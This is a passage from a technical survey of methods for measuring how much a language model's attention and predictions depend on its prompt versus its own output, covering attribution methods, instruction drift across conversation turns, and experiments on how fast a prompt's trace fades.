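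Including the sink would make the prompt's share appear to fall by 24% instead of 50%. Entropy rises, but nearly all of the increase comes from the rise in its maximum, from 5.52 to 6.91 nats. The centre of mass moves further back, from about 99 tokens before the current one to about 549, even though the prompt's share has halved.

Length can distort the lookback ratio too, so it shouldn't be treated as a corrected version of the prompt share. A head that always gave half of its weight to the prompt and half to the last ten tokens the model wrote would have a constant prompt share of 0.5. With the same 199 prompt tokens, its lookback ratio would rise from 0.20 after 50 generated tokens to 0.80 after 800, because the average for the model's own output would include more and more old tokens that receive no weight.

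Many heads probably behave a little like this. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, the average weight on a token 20 places back was 58% to 76% lower than on one 5 places back, depending on the model. The uniform baseline is a useful reference point, but it poorly predicts how a head would spread its attention if it treated prompt tokens no differently from other tokens.

A claim about a trend therefore needs to include the measure, the baseline, how the sink was treated and the lengths involved. A suitable caption for the example would be "prompt share without the first token, averaged over all heads; 199 prompt tokens; uniform baseline falling from 0.80 to 0.20".

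### Matching the measure to the question

Attention mass or prompt share is the natural choice for measuring whether one part of the context is taking attention from another, such as whether a long web page has drawn attention away from the system prompt. However, long segments receive more mass simply because they have more tokens. Comparing runs at the same step, with segments of the same length, removes that problem more reliably than any formula. For example, the researcher could replace the web page with a harmless one of equal length.

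The lookback ratio suits questions about preference, such as whether a head favors source tokens over generated ones when the model writes a date, but padding the prompt distorts it. If the prompt in the example had 1,999 tokens besides the sink instead of 199, and they received the same 0.18 of the attention after 800 generated tokens, the lookback ratio would be 0.15 instead of 0.63, even though the relevant sentence might have the same weight as before. When only one rule or passage matters, it is better to calculate the ratio for that text alone.

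$P/U$ measures something similar and is useful for readers who want to see the baseline, but it is unsuitable for comparing the start of an answer with its end because its maximum possible value changes as the answer grows.

Entropy can help find heads that concentrate on a few tokens. To compare contexts of different lengths, a researcher can divide the entropy by $\ln n$, preferably after excluding the sink. Entropy doesn't show which tokens the head attends to, so a drop in entropy isn't evidence that a model has focused on its instructions.

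The centre of mass is suited to questions about reach. Its main weakness is that it may fall where there is hardly any attention. Before training, Chen and colleagues' model had a centre of mass of 0.72 at the start of its response, but only 16% of its attention was on the middle three-fifths of the prompt, where that point lies. About 64% was on the farthest fifth and 21% on the nearest. Their definition also includes the first token, at the maximum distance of 1, so a stronger attention sink there would look like a longer reach.

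## Tracing contributions across layers instead of reading raw weights

All the measures so far add up raw attention weights, which causes two problems. First, a weight is the fraction of a value vector that a head passes on, but value vectors differ in size, so equal weights can have very unequal effects. Second, the vectors at the model's own earlier tokens may already contain information from the prompt, and using raw weights counts all of it as the model's own output.

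### Counting the size of the value vector

For each token $j$, a head adds the vector $a_{ij}\,v_j W_O$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this whole vector instead of the weight alone:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert.$$

Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to a sink and 0.05 to "thirty" in the returns policy, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.2 and 4. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives contributions of 0.08 for the sink and 0.20 for "thirty", so "thirty" contributes two and a half times as much with one eighth of the weight.

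Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early encoder model, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gave large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but the heads that gave it the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors for it, so the separator was an attention sink. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rare words had longer vectors than common ones, although their weights were no larger. A norm-weighted prompt share can therefore change with vocabulary, for example when an answer moves from product names to connecting phrases.

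Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the norms with human word alignments. They trained German-to-English translation models and used attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. These figures pair the attention at each step with the English word the model is reading in. Pairing it with the word about to be written raised the error rates to 47.7% and 41.4%, so the shift by one position mattered more than the choice of measure. Agreement with human alignments is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the matched German word caused the translation.

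The size of a whole segment's contribution depends on whether the researcher adds the vectors before or after measuring their lengths (norms). Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions total 2 if the researcher adds the lengths, but cancel to 0 if the researcher adds the vectors first. Adding the vectors first is closer to what the model does, but the segments' norms then no longer sum to a fixed total. A report of a norm-weighted prompt share should therefore state how the researcher calculated it.

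### Direct path and relay

A head's output at the current position splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{own output}} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O.$$

Prompt information in the first sum arrives by the direct path. The second sum can also contain prompt information, because earlier layers may have copied it into the vectors at those positions, and this path is called relay. Xiang (2026) defines the two paths this way in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Information that the current position picked up itself in a lower layer and still holds also counts as direct. To measure the two paths, Xiang runs the same text after two different prompts and compares the vectors, since any difference must come from the prompts.

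Xiang also separates prompt information held in the model's vectors from prompt information in the generated text, which anyone could read. Relay can therefore run through vectors or through text, as when the support assistant reuses the "30" it has already written. A method that traces one run of the model back to its input tokens can detect relay through vectors, but it stops at the token "30" and attributes that figure to the model's own output. Tracing the figure back to the policy also requires explaining why the model wrote "30".

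### Multiplying the layers

We can trace relay through vectors by following the attention weights down through the layers. For example, a two-layer model might process a prompt token $p$, an earlier output token $g_1$ and the current token $g_2$. In both layers, $g_2$ gives weights of 0.1 to $p$, 0.6 to $g_1$ and 0.3 to itself. In layer one, $g_1$ gives 0.8 to $p$ and 0.2 to itself. Because $p$ comes first, it can attend only to itself.

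The raw weight on $p$ is 0.10. But $g_2$ can reach $p$ by three paths, and the weight of each path is the product of its steps:

- $g_2$ reads $p$ in layer two: $0.1 \times 1 = 0.10$.
- $g_2$ reads $p$ in layer one and keeps the result: $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$.
- $g_1$ reads $p$ in layer one, and $g_2$ reads $g_1$ in layer two: $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$.

The total is 0.61, of which 0.13 is direct and 0.48 is relay. Multiplying the two attention matrices gives the same total.

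This calculation treats each layer as if it replaced the vectors, although a layer only adds to what the residual stream already holds. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, corrected for this by averaging each layer's attention matrix $W^{(l)}$, itself an average over heads, with the identity matrix $I$, which represents each position keeping its own vector. The product over all $L$ layers is called attention rollout:

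$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

In the example, $g_2$ now puts a weight of 0.05 on $p$, 0.3 on $g_1$ and 0.65 on itself, while $g_1$ puts 0.4 on $p$ and 0.6 on itself. The three paths contribute 0.05, 0.0325 and 0.12, so the total is about 0.20 instead of 0.61. If the residual weight is $r$ instead of one half, the total is $0.2s + 0.41s^2$, where $s = 1 - r$.

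| Weight on the residual | Direct path | Relay | Total on $p$ | Relay as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.130 | 0.480 | 0.610 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.203 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.056 | 34% |

The answer changes because the convention sets how much of each vector comes from attention. Every move from one position to another multiplies the contribution by $s$. The direct path needs one such move and relay needs two, so a larger residual weight shrinks the relayed contribution faster than the direct one. Relay can therefore look like the main route or a minor one under the same attention weights. Choosing a value of one half means assuming, rather than measuring, that the attention output in every layer is as large as the vector already in the stream.

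Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest amount that could pass from $g_2$ down to $p$. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight, so with the half-weight convention the three paths carry 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, or 0.40 in total. The flow is 0.60 to $g_1$ and 0.65 to $g_2$ itself. The three flows add up to 1.65 rather than 1, so they are not shares, and the flow to $p$ can't replace a prompt share.

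The researchers tested both methods on a six-layer encoder they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. In the top layer, this ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, they compared the methods against gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

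Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, which, unlike an encoder, has a causal mask. Suppose every token in a 28-layer model gives the first token 0.40 of its attention, which becomes 0.20 after averaging with the identity matrix. Then only $0.8^{28}$, or 0.2%, of rollout lands on all other tokens combined. Excluding the first token doesn't fully solve the problem, because prompt tokens can't attend to the answer. Weight that reaches the prompt therefore never leaves it, and each further layer can only raise the prompt's share of rollout.

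Rollout has performed poorly in tests on decoders. *AtMan* (2023) introduced a rival method that suppresses attention to parts of the input, and compared it with a version of rollout adapted to a decoder. Rollout located the answer in a passage with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the rival method. Researchers still use rollout, sometimes with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a regression model and states that it describes propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the model's vectors.

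### Splitting a translation between source and prefix

The same question came up in a simpler form in machine translation, before chatbots. In a translation transformer, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. The decoder attends to both the source and its prefix, the words it has already written. A model that relies too much on the prefix may produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source.

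Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to measure this balance. It starts from the score of the most likely next word and works backwards. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$. For an ordinary layer without a bias term, this is

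$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^+}.$$

The method preserves total relevance across layers, so the relevance of the source and the prefix adds up to one at every step. The source's share includes both information that reaches the prediction directly and information carried by the vectors at earlier prefix positions. Softmax and normalisation layers need a linear approximation. Voita and colleagues also had to choose how to treat negative contributions, and dropped them because the heatmaps that included them looked unreasonable.

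The researchers trained English-to-French models on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the results over 1,000 pairs of equal length. The source's contribution fell as the translation grew, with a large drop at the token that ends the sentence. Part of this fall is inevitable because the first step has no prefix and the source's share is therefore 1, so comparisons at a fixed step are more informative. Models trained on more data generally relied more on the source. When the researchers replaced the prefix with fluent but unrelated text, the source's contribution dropped sharply, even after a single wrong token. The drop was smallest in a model trained on both its own translations and correct ones. This supports the idea that ordinary training, which shows only correct prefixes, teaches a model to rely too heavily on its prefix.

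Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a blunter method in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021). They added random noise to the source and to the prefix in turn and measured how much the probability of the next word varied.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, returned to rollout but replaced the raw weights. Their method, ALTI+, splits each layer's output vector $\tilde{x}_i$ into a part $T_i(x_j)$ from every token and checks how close each part is to the whole:

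$$c_{ij} \propto \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right).$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values, and the contributions to each position are scaled to add up to one. The residual stream belongs to the token's own part, so its weight comes from the model instead of a convention. ALTI+ then combines the layers:

$$R^{(l)} = C^{(l)}_{\text{prefix}}\, R^{(l-1)} + C^{(l)}_{\text{source}}.$$

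The last term is what the decoder reads from the source in layer $l$. The other term is source information already present at the prefix positions, including the current one. Splitting $C_{\text{prefix}}$ into the current position and the earlier ones would separate the direct path from relay, but the published results give only the total.

ALTI+ had an error rate of 38.8% on the German–English alignment test, compared with 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for norms with the same output-word matching. The researchers also inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and selected the cases where the translation collapsed. In these, the model made little use of the source. In a multilingual model, the source contributed much less to translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data may act like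 a corrupted one, but they did not test this.

Their measurements also provide a check on the half-weight convention. After 6 encoder layers in one model, 41% of the contribution to a position still came from the token at that position, and after 12 layers in another, over 47% did. If no information leaves a position and comes back, a position keeps about 86% per layer in the first model and 94% in the second. For $g_2$ in the two-layer example, keeping 86% corresponds to a residual weight of 0.8, the last row of the table, where relay is the smaller route. These models were translation encoders, so the numbers may not carry over to a chatbot, but they suggest that one half is too low.

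### Attribution methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods are mostly designed to identify which passage of the prompt an answer depends on, and several do not measure how much the answer depends on the prompt overall.

Lan and colleagues designed MACS (Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score) to be cheap enough to run during generation. It first takes the attention on the model's own output and spreads it evenly over the $N$ prompt tokens, as a rough allowance for relay. For each prompt token $i$, it then takes the largest resulting value $a'_i$ among the heads of each layer, adds a floor and multiplies over layers:

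$$C_i = \prod_{l}\left(0.8\,\max_h a'^{(l,h)}_i + 0.2\right).$$

The product gives higher scores to tokens that receive strong attention throughout the network. In a four-layer model, a token with a value of 0.3 in every layer would score about five times as high as one with 0.9 in a single layer and zero in the others. However, strong attention in one layer may be enough to copy a number.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1 8B on 350 questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. They scored how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens, where 1 is perfect. MACS scored 0.601, a newer form of relevance propagation called AttnLRP 0.565, AtMan 0.315, rollout 0.147 and random ranking 0.113. These scores are generous because they use the best generation step for each question, and picking that step requires knowing the answer. A separate test removed tokens in order of importance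 and compared the resulting text with the original. MACS and AttnLRP scored almost the same on it, at 0.315 and 0.323, and rollout scored 0.082.

The allowance for relay added almost nothing to the score, which was 0.600 without it. The allowance also makes MACS useless for measuring prompt share, because every head's adjusted attention to the prompt adds up to exactly 1. In the two-layer example, where the prompt is a single token, $p$ would get an adjusted weight of 1 no matter how $g_2$ divided its attention.

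Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tackled relay through text. Their framework, CAGE, takes any method that scores the influence of earlier text on a new sentence, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. It then follows the influence back through the generated sentences. If $A$ holds the scaled scores, the sum over all chains is

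$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose 0.9 of the influence on the assistant's sentence about thirty days comes from the returns policy and 0.1 from the system prompt. For the next sentence, which gives the last date for the return, 0.2 comes from the policy, 0.1 from the customer's message and 0.7 from the sentence about thirty days. The policy's total influence on the second sentence is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.83$, of which only 0.2 is direct and the rest comes through the first sentence.

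Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using arithmetic problems, fact retrieval and questions that need several steps. One test measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed to solve an arithmetic problem. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average across all 20. The gain depended heavily on the underlying scoring method. For Llama 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.262 to 0.437 when the scores came from replacing sentences, but only from 0.148 to 0.153 when they came from attention multiplied by gradients. CAGE also did better in every reported test of whether deleting the top-ranked sentences made the original answer less likely.

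As in MACS, the prompt's total is 1 by construction. Every chain must end in the prompt, so CAGE attributes nothing to the model's general knowledge or to chance in sampling. If the assistant invented a return date, CAGE would still divide the responsibility for it among the prompt's sentences.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that some heads are much more informative than others. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta$ and scores a source passage $s$ by

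$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a^{(l,h)}(s),$$

where $a^{(l,h)}(s)$ is the head's attention mass on the passage, averaged over the tokens of the sentence to be explained. To learn the coefficients, the researchers hide random parts of the input, measure how the probability of the model's original sentence changes and fit the scores to predict those changes. They used 2,000 training examples with 32 such removals each, which costs about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new sentence takes less than half the time of one run.

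The tests of AT2 used Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model whose written reasoning served as source text. AT2 predicted the effect of removals better than gradients or a plain average over heads. It roughly matched a method that repeats the removals for every new example, with at least 32 runs each time. AT2's advantage over plain averaging was greatest for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging worked poorly. Coefficients learned from general instruction data performed about as well as those learned from the task itself, so AT2 is less likely to have merely memorised where answers occur in one dataset.

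AT2 can score prompt passages and the model's own reasoning together, but its scores are hard to compare between sentences of an answer. It is fitted to maximize correlation within each example, so a score of 2 for one sentence may not mean the same as a score of 2 for the next. The removals also leave the generated text in place, so AT2 may give the policy a low score for the return date once the assistant has written "30".

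*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same idea to find the image regions behind each step of a vision-language model's reasoning. Its method was trained only on examples with correct final answers, so it may be less reliable for explaining wrong ones. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns to rank a model's internal components instead of its input tokens. It ranked first on a public benchmark for locating such components, scoring 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. It does not divide influence between prompt and output, but it might help researchers choose which attention heads to plot.

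### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Can it separate the direct path from relay? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-weighted attention | One run, plus the value vectors | No, it covers one layer at a time |
| Rollout | Full attention matrices; work grows with the square of the length | Yes, for relay through vectors, by adding up the two groups of paths |
| Attention flow | The same matrices; work grows with the fourth power of the length | Not cleanly, because paths compete for capacity |
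| Relevance propagation | One backward pass per explained token | No, it gives their total |
| ALTI+ | A vector for every pair of positions in each layer | Yes, for relay through vectors, with a small change |
| MACS | About 12% more memory and 24% less speed in its test | No, it spreads relay evenly over the prompt |
| CAGE | One set of scores per generated sentence | Only relay through text from everything else |
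| AT2 | About 64,000 runs once, then under half a run per sentence | No |

Rollout and ALTI+ need attention from every position, including those in the prompt, so the segment sums used for a plot are not enough. The attention matrix for 4,000 tokens, averaged over heads, takes 32 MB per layer at two bytes per number.

AT2 is a good choice for finding the passage behind a particular sentence, provided the researcher is able to train it, and CAGE is useful when the answer builds on several earlier steps. Neither can show that an answer is drifting away from its prompt. Norm-weighted attention is a modest but safe improvement on raw weights for detecting that drift. ALTI+ comes closest to measuring the two paths, but it would need adapting to decoder-only models, where its totals would also shift towards the prompt with depth. A researcher who uses rollout should report results for at least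 two residual weights, since a conclusion about relay that holds at 0.5 may reverse at 0.8.

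## Reading a falling curve: dilution, conversation turns and instruction drift

Plots of the attention mass on a prompt usually slope downwards as an answer or a conversation gets longer. This fall is called attention decay, whatever its cause. The simplest cause is dilution, in which the prompt loses share as the context grows. The evidence only partly supports many researchers' suspicion that attention decay explains instruction drift, a model's gradual departure from its instructions. Extra attention to an instruction improves compliance, but drift also depends on the model, the topic and the kind of instruction, and dilution alone doesn't explain those differences.

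### Eight rounds of self-chat

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) let two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, and one played the user. To test the other copy, the agent, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a probe question and let the agent answer again. For example, if the agent's system prompt was "Always reply in French", the probe might be a question about visiting London, and a short program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The benchmark contains 100 system prompts, which cover languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Each comes with a program that scores answers from 0 to 1, so no human or model has to judge them.

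In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over successive rounds. It also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only pick up from that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

Li and colleagues measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, so their behaviour and attention results come from different models. They plotted one of the smaller model's 1,024 heads over 12 conversations. That head's attention mass on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. They say only that drift and attention decay occur together, and offer a causal link as a hypothesis.

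The paper explains the shape of the curve geometrically. It proves that, in a simplified transformer without feedforward networks, if the system prompt's vectors lie in a narrow cone, the tokens the model generates stay close to that cone. User text can point in new directions and widen the cone. However, the proof concerns the region the vectors occupy, not how much attention each token receives, so it doesn't establish that the attention mass stays flat. The guarantee for random user tokens also has little practical relevance, because with the 70B model's 8,192 dimensions it takes effect only after about 33,000 tokens, eight times what Llama 2's context can hold.

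Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the attention mass on the system prompt at every step. If a head gives the system prompt a mass of $\pi$, the method changes it to

$$\pi' = \pi^k, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

The correction multiplies every weight on the system prompt by $\pi^k/\pi$ and every other weight by $(1-\pi^k)/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the total weight on the system prompt, so the weights still sum to one. With $k = 0.5$, a total of 0.81 becomes 0.90 and a total of 0.04 becomes 0.20. The correction is strongest where the prompt has lost most of its share.

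The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. One method repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three can damage a model's general ability, so the researchers compared them at settings that reduced accuracy by similar amounts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Split-softmax matched or beat both alternatives on average, but it did best in the early rounds, and repetition did better in the later ones. If attention decay were the main problem, a method that counteracts it should have its clearest advantage late in the conversation.

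### The same diagnosis for computer code

Tian and Zhang (2025; first version 2024) made a similar argument about programming in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. In five code models, the last layer's attention to the user's prompt fell as the program grew. They suspected that the models then overlooked requirements, and noted that incorrect programs were about 60% longer on average than correct ones. Incorrect programs were also longer when they compared tasks of the same difficulty. The difference in length is weak evidence for dilution, because misunderstanding a task may well lead a model to write a longer program.

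Their method leaves the attention weights alone. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with the important words masked, then combines the two sets of output scores:

$$\text{new scores} = \omega \cdot \text{scores}_{\text{full}} + (1-\omega)\cdot \text{scores}_{\text{masked}}.$$

With $\omega$ above 1, this exaggerates the effect of the masked words, much as classifier-free guidance does for a system prompt. The largest gain was on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, where DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's solve rate rose from 75.6% to 88.5%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the average gain across six models was 1.9 percentage points. When a test case is available, the method switches on only after the model's first program has failed it, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Even without the second attempt, the result would show that the models do better when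 the prompt has more influence, but not that falling attention had weakened that influence.

### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

In October 2026, Xiang measured how long a prompt leaves a trace inside the model, using the comparison described in the previous section, in which the same text follows two different prompts. The trace is the difference between the residual-stream vectors of the two runs:

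$$\Delta_l(t) = h'_l(t) - h_l(t).$$

Here $h_l(t)$ and $h'_l(t)$ are the vectors after layer $l$, $t$ tokens beyond the end of each prompt.

The two prompts in each pair differed in one word, in phrasing, in language or completely, with 100 pairs of each kind. Eight human-written Wikipedia passages followed each pair. Xiang averaged the difference over the passages to keep the part of the trace that doesn't depend on the text after the prompt. He then measured its size at distances from 16 to 1,024 tokens (2,048 for the Qwen models). The size fell roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the trace halves each time the distance doubles. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, it loses about a third each time and is down to 8% of its initial size after six doublings.

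| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In the deeper layers of trained models, most exponents lie between 0.55 and 0.7. A trained model loses the trace faster than an untrained one with the same design. A larger change leaves a larger trace, but it fades at almost the same rate. In a late layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change. All these models are small and none had instruction training, so a chatbot may lose the trace of its system prompt at a different rate.

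When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the Wikipedia passages, the deep layers of trained Pythia-1b lost the trace more slowly, with exponents 0.09 to 0.18 lower. Untrained models showed no change. Shuffling leaves the number of tokens about the same, so dilution can't explain the slower loss. Perhaps coherent text gives the deep layers more relevant recent material to attend to, but Xiang did not test this.

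### What the theory guarantees

Dilution has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose the highest and lowest scores a head gives at some step differ by $\Delta$. With $n$ visible tokens, no single weight can then exceed $e^{\Delta}/n$, so for a prompt of $P$ tokens and $t$ later ones,

$$M_{\text{prompt}} \le \frac{P\,e^{\Delta}}{P+t}.$$

If $\Delta$ has a fixed limit, even a head that strongly prefers the prompt must eventually give it a share that shrinks about as fast as $1/t$. Xiang carries this bound through all $L$ layers of a transformer and, under a further condition on the normalisation steps, proves that the size of the prompt difference $\delta(t)$ in the last layer satisfies

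$$\delta(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The $1/t$ factor comes from dilution of the direct path, and the logarithmic factors come from relay, which is possible in every layer after the first. For the same text, the prompt's effect on the next token must therefore eventually vanish, and relay can slow this only by logarithmic factors.

At practical lengths, though, the bound is useless. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median $\Delta$ is 17 to 18, so $e^{\Delta}$ is more than ten million. Attention mass can never exceed 1, and for a 30-token prompt the bound would drop below 1 only after several hundred million tokens. The model's context holds 2,048. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents in the table.

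The theory fits untrained models better, whose attention is nearly uniform. A simplified version that assumes uniform attention and fits one strength per layer closely reproduces the curves for untrained Pythia-1b.

### Why attention to the prompt is a poor guide

Xiang also split the trace in Pythia-160m into the direct path and relay. From the second layer on, relay carried 73% to 97% of the late trace in the untrained model, and barely faded in the deeper layers. During training, relay began to fade faster. By the end, it carried 41% to 56% of the late trace, and the two parts partly cancelled each other, so we can't tell how fast the whole trace fades from how fast either part does.

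Attention to the prompt predicted the fading of the prompt's trace only around steps 512 to 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Earlier in training, it did not capture prompt information that arrived by relay. Later, much of the attention weight went to attention sinks, which carried nothing specific to the prompt. Weighting the attention by the value vectors did not solve the problem. For a fully trained model, even an accurately measured fall in attention mass may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly the prompt's trace disappears.

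The fading began between steps 128 and 512, when the first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention, so the sinks did not start it.

The results above concern the trace a prompt leaves when the text is fixed. When a model writes its own text, that text can preserve part of the prompt. Xiang let two models write freely from three sets of prompts and trained a simple classifier to tell from a short stretch of words which prompt had come first. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still tell which language the prompt was in, with accuracies of 81% and 84%, against 50% for guessing. Yet in the experiments with fixed text, the trace of a prompt's language faded almost as fast as that of a single changed word. A French prompt probably leads to French text because the first words are French and each new word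 continues from them.

### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grows with the length of the context:

$$\text{new score} = \text{score} + s\,\ln\frac{q+1}{P},$$

where $q$ is the position of the current token and $s$ sets the strength. At $s = 1$, the boost offsets the $1/t$ loss of a uniform head. It doesn't restore the attention the prompt had at the start, however. With a 30-token prompt followed by 970 other tokens, a uniform head would give the prompt about half of its attention instead of 3%.

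As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. The table shows the rise in perplexity and the exponents in layers 6 and 11 of trained Pythia-160m.

| Strength $s$ | Boost on the prompt: exponents | Perplexity | Placebo: exponents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 and 0.65 | – | 0.56 and 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.31 and 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.48 and 0.63 | +1.3% |
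| 1 | 0.11 and 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.34 and 0.53 | +10.3% |

The boost on the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did, so disruption of the model can't explain the whole effect. At full strength, the placebo still produced about half the effect of the real boost in layer 6 and 30% in layer 11, probably because the first tokens after the prompt already carry some of the prompt's information and relay it.

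A separate version, with a boost fitted to each head, reversed the fading but raised perplexity by at least 140%. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these models. That seems a little too strong, because the boost makes the prompt far more prominent than normal, which might also overcome fading from other causes.

### More French, and more talk about French

The milder boost also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it generate 2,048 tokens. Setting $s = 0.5$ raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31%, without a boost, to 94%. For the 1.5B version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

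In the 1.5B model, a constant boost worked just as well as one of the same average size that grew with the context. If the instruction's shrinking share of attention were the whole problem, the growing boost should have worked better. The result is more consistent with the simpler explanation that extra attention to an instruction helps at any context length.

As a side effect, boosting made the 1.5B model discuss the instruction itself more often in long single answers. The share of answers that did so in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler, because the model had to keep writing after its story had ended.

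Eight-turn conversations avoided the forced length. The 1.5B model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations without a boost, 91% with the stronger growing boost and 88% with the matching constant boost. Each group had 32 conversations, so the last two figures differ by only one conversation, and Xiang treats all these differences as trends. First replies contained more echoes than usual, but late replies did not.

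### A staircase and a smooth decline

Li and colleagues found that attention to the prompt stayed flat during each reply and dropped between replies, whereas dilution would produce a smooth decline. Xiang found such a decline in the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, where attention to the prompt followed $1/t$ on average up to 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% around that line. The prompt share therefore fell but stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the uniform baseline.

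Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a flat curve. Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens and every message has 200. The table shows how much attention mass two heads place on the system prompt at the start and end of a reply. The first head attends equally to all tokens, and the second ignores the tokens the model wrote and attends equally to the rest.

| Round | Uniform head | Head that ignores the model's replies |
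|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 to 0.111 | 0.200 to 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.077 to 0.059 | 0.111 to 0.111 |
| 8 | 0.016 to 0.015 | 0.030 to 0.030 |

By round 8, even the uniform head's curve would look flat, because 200 more tokens make little difference to a context of 3,000. In round 1, that curve falls 44% during the reply, more than the 31% it falls over the user's next message. Dilution can therefore explain flat stretches late in a conversation, but not early ones.

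The second head produces the kind of staircase that Li and colleagues plotted. Their head may work the same way, and plotting its attention to the user's messages would show whether it does. If their sum over the system prompt included the first token of the context, a steady sink there could also have flattened the curve.

Averages over many heads look more like dilution. The decline that Tian and Zhang found in the last layer occurred within single answers, without any user turns. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) averages over layers and reports that attention to any one earlier turn falls as a dialogue gets longer. The flat stretches may therefore occur only in certain heads.

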